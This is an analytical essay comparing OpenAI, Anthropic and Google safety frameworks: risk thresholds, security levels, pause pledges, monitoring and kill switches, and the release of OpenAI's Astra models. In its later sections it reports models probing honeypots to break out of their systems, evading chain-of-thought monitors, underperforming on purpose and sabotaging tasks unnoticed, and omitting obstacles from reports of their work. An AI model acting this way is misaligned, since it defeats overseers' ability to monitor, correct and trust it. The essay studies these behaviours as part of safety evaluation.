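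The same reasoning applies to Heron. Suppose its testers cannot tell whether it gives a novice dangerous help in biology. Better filters and closer monitoring would cost $20 million, including revenue lost from customers who leave in annoyance. If Heron is dangerous, these measures would avert an expected $1 billion of harm. The company should adopt them if the probability that Heron is dangerous is above 2 per cent ($20 million divided by $1 billion).

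If the testers put the probability at 10 per cent, doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 million, against $20 million for the safeguards. The company should install them even though they will prove unnecessary nine times in ten. If they would avert only half the harm, the threshold probability rises to 4 per cent, and the company should still install them. But if the only precaution were a delay costing $300 million, the threshold would be 30 per cent, and the company should release the model while it looks for better evidence or a cheaper precaution. This is a good reason to attach cheap measures to an early alert and keep expensive ones for a stronger finding.

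The result depends heavily on whose losses are counted. If Heron's maker would bear only $50 million of the harm, its own threshold would be 20/50, or 40 per cent, and it would release the model at a 10 per cent risk, which is far too high for everyone else. The same pressure can distort a company's judgement of whether a model has reached a level. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy was that the old thresholds triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them.

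The rule becomes less useful as the possible loss grows. If the safeguards would avert $1 trillion of harm, a probability of just 0.002 per cent is enough to justify spending $20 million on them, and no test of a language model can establish a probability that low. The rule would then justify almost any affordable precaution on almost any doubt. Someone who finds that absurd would have to argue that the trillion-dollar figure is wrong or that the precaution has greater drawbacks than it seems to, such as keeping vaccine researchers from useful answers.

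### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Google's cyber uplift CCL but not the CCL itself. The model also stayed below the CCLs for weapons and for AI research, and below a separate CCL, which Google has since dropped, for cyberattacks carried out by the model itself.

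Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. More frequent tests reduce *T* and an early start on safeguards reduces *L*, the two delays in the buffer formula, so the remaining distance to the CCL gives more protection than before. Suppose Google had cut these delays from the six and three months used above to two and one. At a four-month doubling time, the buffer it needed would have fallen from 4.8 to 1.7. The case is evidence that the alert works and that people respond to it. But the framework gives neither the real intervals nor the distance from the alert to the CCL, so the case can't show whether the alert came early enough.

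In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 weapons threshold. It could no longer argue, as it had for earlier models, that the model was safely below the threshold, but it had not established that Opus 4 was above it either.

Anthropic's policy already required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, the company predicted a substantial period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the danger. Anthropic therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. These included *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The policy also required a second assessment to confirm that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4.

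This decision was probably right under the cost-loss rule, which justifies a precaution against even a small probability of harm if the burden is small and the possible loss is very large. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable, and the possible harm was someone obtaining a weapon of mass destruction they could not otherwise have built. The decision was also easier because Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month and so had less to build.

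Google and Anthropic differ more in their burden of proof than in their tests. Google accepts the risk of a model once an assessment has put it below every level. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards if the company could not show that a model was below the threshold. An ambiguous result might therefore lead to more testing at Google and to full safeguards at Anthropic, at least in fields where Google's levels depend on showing that a model can do something. OpenAI came close to Anthropic's approach in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating.

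### Saturated tests and weak elicitation

Anthropic could not settle the question about Opus 4 partly because its tests had become too easy. A test is *saturated* when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from the rest. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. These results meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they were not strong evidence that it was high.

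An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron is dangerous in biology. A dangerous model passes a quiz 99 per cent of the time, and a harmless one passes it 90 per cent of the time because the questions are now easy for any good model. If Heron passes, the probability of danger rises only from 10 to about 11 per cent. A fail would have cut it to about 1 per cent, so the quiz was useful when models still failed it. After saturation, models almost always pass, which is the less informative result.

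Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial as a harder test, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result would have applied to an old model. In the buffer formula, the test's duration is added to the delay. If a trial took a year and ability doubled every four months, models would be eight times as capable by the time the results arrived.

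*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out everything a model can do, and testers who do it badly will record a score that is too low. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. These included *best-of-N*, in which the tester asks for several answers and keeps the best, and *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.

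If a model solves a task on 20 per cent of single attempts, it will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89 per cent of the time. A tester who tries once may therefore underestimate how useful the model would be to an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and began to track such gaps. Its 2025 policy then required testers to remove the model's safety training, fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools, and allow for the scaffolding and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have.

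Google points out that attackers may put much more effort into eliciting an ability than the company puts into measuring it, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it can use its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect any outside group to try much harder than its own researchers already do. Even careful elicitation would fail to reveal the abilities of a model that recognises a test or underperforms on purpose, and better prompting alone will not fix that.

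Anthropic has also come to rely on its own rate of progress as an indicator, and its 2026 documents show how hard that is to measure. Its automated research threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that the *system card* for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that the card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than both, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below or above the threshold of 2. The choice of indicator affects the result even more than this uncertainty does. According to The Indian Express, staff with access to the best internal model told METR in an informal poll that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Anthropic's threshold doesn't measure productivity, but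 someone who relied on them would think that the company had passed the threshold long ago.

Anthropic and its outside reviewer also disagreed about when the threshold was crossed. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The next day, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

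The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. A forecast can therefore trigger it before any single model does, which gives the company some of the warning that Google gets from a separate alert threshold. However, outsiders can check a forecast only after the event. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, each with a less demanding version of the same safeguards.

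## What each level requires, and who can raise, lower or waive it

When a company treats a model as having reached a level, it must restrict what users can get from the model, protect the weights, sometimes control how its own staff use the model, and pause if the other measures are not ready. The companies describe these safeguards at length but say much less about how a restriction ends. Each has also left itself ways to meet only some of these requirements.

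### The package attached to a level

At High, OpenAI lets its engineers choose how to protect Heron against misuse, as long as they cover every plausible known route to severe harm. They can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitors will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. A version sold to the public would depend mainly on the first two arguments. A version for twenty vaccine institutes could answer questions more freely, because OpenAI would have checked who was using it.

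The duties also vary by field. In cybersecurity, High adds a requirement for safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use. To meet it, the engineers might show that Heron cannot carry out a harmful plan by itself, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would catch it in time, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. The first argument will stop working as models improve. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI lists only security controls at High and treats the level mainly as a time to prepare for Critical.

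Google requires deployment safeguards at its misuse levels only when a model is released outside the company, because it thinks background checks and access limits are enough to stop its own staff from misusing the model. At its AI research levels, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered employees as well as customers, but for internal use it allowed access controls and monitoring instead of intensive red-teaming.

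A model in internal use can have extensive access. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI employees can connect a model to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also set out steps for when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The company could first use quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, sending biology questions to a weaker model or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

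### Five levels of security against theft

Google takes its security scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defined five levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nowhere |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | As "2+", for the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
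| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | When AI has substantially accelerated AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence agencies | When AI can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Nowhere |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition. It starts from RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-funded attackers outside government, for example through background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

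Google sets the security level by weighing the harm from a theft against the burden of preventing it. It accepts that states might want to steal a model good at cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to automate too and concludes that stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for fully automated research because a thief with enough computing power could soon build something far more dangerous than the stolen model.

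For weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. This is true of a lone novice, but a criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could leak them, and the novice would only have to download them. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, so the case for level 2+ depends on how likely a more capable thief is to pass the weights on.

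No company can reach RAND's top level just by deciding to adopt it. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that this level is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. At the lower levels, Google follows the goals and principles of RAND's report but doesn't promise to carry out every measure in it, so two companies could both claim level 3 with different protections.

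### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered roughly the attackers in RAND's first three levels: hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on the standard.

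Anthropic's rule on insiders is weaker than it sounds because it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by access rather than skill. Anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request it, counted as sophisticated. The standard therefore covered only "basic" insiders, such as a receptionist, and not engineers who worked with the weights every day.

For deployment, Anthropic had to build several layers of defence, so that later layers might catch what earlier ones missed. It had to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was still operating within the accepted risk. It could give trusted users a version with fewer restrictions if other controls offered equivalent assurance. The same standard applied when a partner company ran the model on its own computers.

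Red-teamers also had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently" get seriously dangerous help. A single successful jailbreak would not necessarily fail the test. Anthropic did not set a number of hours or a pass mark, because the right mark depended on how well it could monitor users and repair weaknesses. It warned that a model might never pass if the developer published the weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.

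### Who decides, and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leaders can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice.

Above them, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but it may have to do so after the decision has taken effect. It can order a product off the market, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

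Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, and sought comments from other teams and outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to go ahead. Before doing so, they had to share their decision, the reports and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The policy gave neither body an explicit veto over a release, though the board had to approve changes to the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer's part in the decision is a stronger check than OpenAI's safety group, which only advises, but its strength depends largely on how free the officer is to disagree with the chief executive.

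Google has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a disagreement, but it assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who at Google could stop a release, or whether that person also has to meet a sales target.

OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The firms can look for failures and report on them, but OpenAI still makes the decision to release. ITPro also reports that California is suing the company over its internal culture, which the state's attorney general alleges puts growth and rapid development before safety. If that allegation is right, the firms' findings will help only if OpenAI's leaders act on them.

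### Exceptions for what competitors do

All three companies have allowed a competitor's conduct to affect their own safeguards, though under different conditions. They reason that protecting one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

OpenAI's exception is the one that could weaken Heron's safeguards. The change must add no meaningful overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The exception covers High or Critical systems that another company has developed, whether or not they have been released. Separately, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

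Google compares its models with other developers' models as part of its ordinary assessment. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own is likely to add little risk. It can also accept less than its recommended level of security if its protection matches or exceeds that of similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google therefore only has to match a careless competitor's security, while OpenAI has to be more protective than the competitor. Google's framework does not require it to announce that it has used this allowance.

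In 2023 Anthropic refused to count information that other companies' models made available. By May 2025, a footnote to Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures, and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

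Under all these clauses, every company can reason correctly and the outcome can still be bad. Suppose five companies sell models that could help a terrorist, and none has good safeguards. With one such model on the market, the chance of an attack is 3 per cent a year, and each further model adds 0.05 percentage points, for a total of 3.2 per cent. Any one company can truthfully say that protecting its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points, but if all five protected their models, they would remove the entire 3.2 per cent risk.

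OpenAI's condition about overall risk does not solve this, because an increase of 0.05 points is hardly meaningful. Its promise to stay more protective than the competitor helps more. Two companies that both kept this promise could not undercut each other, but a third could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own. Google says its security recommendations will work only if the entire industry follows them. That is a better argument for common rules than for Google relaxing its own safeguards before such rules exist.

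### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed to not training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The main text made no exception for competitors' actions, but a footnote already qualified the commitment.

Version 3.0 removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its announcement, Anthropic explained at length how it now separates its own plans from its advice to the industry, but did not mention the pledge. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals on which it will grade its own progress. In some circumstances, outside experts must now publicly review its Risk Reports.

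Anthropic gave three reasons for the restructuring: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but thought that would undermine the policy's purpose. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

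These reasons explain why Anthropic could not promise to meet the higher standards, but it could still promise to stop if it did not meet them, since a company can always stop on its own. To justify dropping that promise, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would do little good, or would leave the lead to less careful developers. That may be true, but a pledge that lapses when competitors are close does not restrain a company in a tight race, when it is most tempted to cut corners.

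A better argument for the change comes from Williams and Freund, who reported that the old thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them. The new policy weakens that incentive by making such a declaration less burdensome for Anthropic, but the declaration also protects the public less.

Companies have paused since then without an unconditional pledge. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026. According to InfoCom, it did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as independent of any safety incident. These cases are some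 evidence that a leading company can withstand a pause of a few weeks, but poor evidence about the year-long pause that a missing security standard might require.

### How a restriction ends

Anthropic's 2025 policy had the clearest rules for lifting a restriction. Anthropic could redeploy a withdrawn model once the model met the ASL-3 deployment standard. It could resume training once it had implemented the security standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the model.

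The policy had no equivalent rule for safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary. This could have mattered for Claude Opus 4, which received ASL-3 protection before anyone had established that the model needed it. Anthropic did have to reapprove the safeguards every year, but the purpose was to confirm that they were still suitable.

Google can lower a recommended security level if its understanding of the risk changes, or if public models with the same abilities have weaker security. It can also revise a model's safety case after release, for example because of an incident, and must submit material changes for review. Its only test for relaxing a safeguard is its usual judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

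OpenAI's 2025 framework has no separate rule for lifting restrictions, so the company had to work one out during the pauses of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff examined each workload separately and let it resume when it met the new security standard, prioritising safety and alignment research. For two weeks, the company paused one type of training on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

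OpenAI ended the pause sensibly. It tied each restart to repairing the weakness that had caused the stop, and began with work that would do less damage if the repair had failed. But it wrote the standard for restarting during the pause, and judged for itself when each workload met that standard.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had set out early guidelines for such decisions. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.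 Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The company is unlikely to have reached the rigour of the nuclear industry in six weeks. The requirement could still be useful because someone has to write down why a job is safe before it runs, but the value of an approval depends on who gives it and how often they refuse.

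### Alarms that run on minutes

In August 2026, OpenAI described a procedure for responding to worrying agent activity faster than a chief executive could convene a committee. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects such activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

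The rule requires teams to justify continuing rather than pausing, which makes sense because pausing one job is cheap. Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and would avert $5 million of damage if the alarm were real. Under the cost-loss rule, the teams should pause if the probability of a real breach is above 1 per cent. With a threshold this low, most alarms would be false. People who have been woken by forty false alarms may be quick to assume the next one is false too, so they could end up applying a strict rule laxly.

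OpenAI applied the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to cut monitoring that uses this much computing power.

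On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system for carrying out a stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Researchers must register each job, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. Raj reports that if Control Room fails, it denies all requests for output. The system covers research; OpenAI already had separate ways to take down models it serves to customers.

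The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the response. If the alert takes its full 30 minutes and the teams take their full 30, an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and the order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also distinguishes detecting a problem from stopping a job.

OpenAI can shorten the wait by letting software order a stop. The Insider reports that the monitor, an AI model, can signal Control Room to stop a job. Work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI has therefore moved the authority to stop work from people to software for the clearest breaches. This is easier to accept than letting software approve a release, because a mistaken stop wastes some computing time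 and people can correct it.

According to CIOL, a stop may also leave the underlying research process running, though without permission to use the model. If Heron had already written and started a program that copied files, stopping Heron would not necessarily stop the program. OpenAI has published no independent test of the control under different conditions, and no figures on how often the control has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

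## What the upper tiers say and what happened when models reached them

In August 2026, OpenAI had to work out what Critical, the highest level in its framework, required while a model that might have reached it was already running on the company's computers. The level had existed since December 2023. OpenAI had described what a Critical model could do, but had written almost nothing about how to keep one safe. Anthropic and Google left similar gaps at the top of their scales.

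### The top of each scale

OpenAI defines Critical separately in each of its three fields. In biology and chemistry, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat without human involvement. In cybersecurity, under the definition OpenAI restated in September 2026, a model is Critical if it can find *zero-days* (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) at every level of severity and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems by itself. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. In AI self-improvement, a model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that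 pace for several months.

Under the 2025 framework, the required response is for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is a sensible way to write a rule that nobody can finish yet, because the missing details delay the company instead of exposing the public to risk. But OpenAI also decides when its specification is good enough for development to resume.

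Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 and never finished defining it. By 2025 it had named some abilities that would require ASL-4, including the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research. For that ability, it set ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, as the minimum. It left most of the ASL-4 standards to a later update and said even less about ASL-5.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the numbered scale. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the ASL-3 measures still apply across Anthropic's models. Anthropic now recommends stronger security for the whole industry, at RAND's fourth level and with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

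Anthropic sets out its own plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to be at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses, and Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could achieve this. It compared its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and counted the goal as complete on 6 October. The goal was more specific than most of the thresholds, but missing it would not have required Anthropic to stop anything.

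Google's highest security recommendation is RAND level 4, for fully automated AI research. Google says this works only if the whole field adopts it. Since Google may match the security of similar models, the recommendation would have little force if its competitors stayed at level 2.

The AI research thresholds show how differently the companies place their upper levels.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company attaches to it |
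|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | A model that could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress | Closer monitoring, security research and alignment assessments |
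| Google, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | RAND level 3, recommended |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team improving AI | RAND level 4, recommended |

A company whose progress had tripled in speed would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures against the 2024 pace, while Anthropic measures against the pace it would expect without much help from AI.

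### Why the details came late

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends leaving the details open. Nuclear operators commonly carry out extensive risk assessments, but AI risk management is still in its infancy and could take decades to mature through research alone. Strict rules written now might be wrong, but waiting for that research might mean writing them too late. He therefore wants companies to treat their commitments like their products, releasing a rough version early and improving it as problems appear. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the key open questions.

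This argument is persuasive about the technical details. OpenAI could hardly have written its 2026 controls in 2023, because it designed several of them to fix weaknesses exposed by the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the Critical level does badly on Karnofsky's own test. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it still didn't say which safeguards a Critical model would need, which was the most obvious open question.

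The objection to waiting is that a company will then write its rules under pressure, because by the time a model reaches the level, the company has spent a great deal of money on it and competitors may have something similar. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is the best evidence for this worry. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also notes that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it. It doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and the timing can't establish that it did, but the two figures show how much more investors had at stake by 2026.

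The same case is also evidence that writing a rule early is not enough, since Anthropic wrote this one early. In another post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises in making important decisions, and that breaking those promises will make future coordination harder. He reports that Karnofsky advocated the change and now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake.

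Still, a company can decide who declares that a model has reached an upper tier, what work stops while safeguards are missing, and who outside the company checks the safeguards before work resumes, all without knowing anything about the model. Only the engineering has to wait until more is known. OpenAI had already decided what work would stop, and Astra was the first test of that rule.

### Astra reaches Critical

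Astra did so well in OpenAI's tests in the first week of August 2026 that, on the night of 6 August, the company concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights.

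It is debatable whether this satisfied the rule to halt development. On 7 August OpenAI only suspected that the model had reached the level, and the rule applies to models that have reached it. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it could argue that the new controls were the missing specification. But OpenAI's own staff wrote those controls, and the company wanted to continue, which is what worries critics of late rules. In OpenAI's favour, it held back its largest training run until 28 August, which must have been expensive.

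OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Part of its evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. These flaws became public between June and August, after Astra's knowledge cut-off at the end of April. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

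Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that started when the browser opened a file, escaped the *sandbox* meant to contain it, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control.

These results are more convincing than a high quiz score, because a model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody knew about. They are weaker evidence that the model met the definition, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems and flaws of all severity levels, while OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen the higher rating because the case was close. If that rating was too high, it was the safer mistake, since it would delay the company somewhat, whereas underrating the model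 could put everyone else at risk.

### Why OpenAI accepted the remaining risk

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced its doubts. It argued that its safeguards covered two ways the model could lead to severe harm, through misuse by people or through its own unauthorised actions.

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, it refused 91.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, watches for suspicious patterns across conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

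OpenAI also restricted access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. The general version can review code for security problems but refuses to write a demonstration attack. A small group of testers got access for advanced cyber work, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published results reflect what Astra can do with Daybreak Blue access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer can get from it.

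On unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. It built *honeypots*, tests that tempt a model to break into surrounding systems when its assigned task is too hard. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Monitors also check Astra's actions whenever it uses tools, whether for customers or staff, and can stop it.

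A model that behaved well in 100 out of 100 honeypot tests could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, so a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to stress that seeing no failures did not prove the model was reliable.

The monitors may also be less effective for Astra than they were for Sol. They read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These findings weaken the argument that a monitor would catch Astra if it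 tried to hide something. OpenAI points out that they come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, so they are not evidence that Astra would do so uninstructed.

Much of OpenAI's case is a comparison with Sol that doesn't account for the difference in ability between the two models. If a new model were half as likely to misbehave but could do ten times as much damage, the expected harm would be five times as high. The test in OpenAI's framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and improvement over the previous model doesn't show that they do.

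### GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it did so because it was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it told users what it had done. Both concerns are about the model's behaviour, which OpenAI's levels don't measure. One of the clearest examples of a company withholding a model on safety grounds therefore had little to do with the levels OpenAI had built for such decisions.

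GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its system card at length. OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The self-improvement tests included finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip, and cutting the training time of a small language model. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

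The card leaves some doubt about whether OpenAI had fixed the problems that led it to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising an evaluation. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be better than GPT-6.1.

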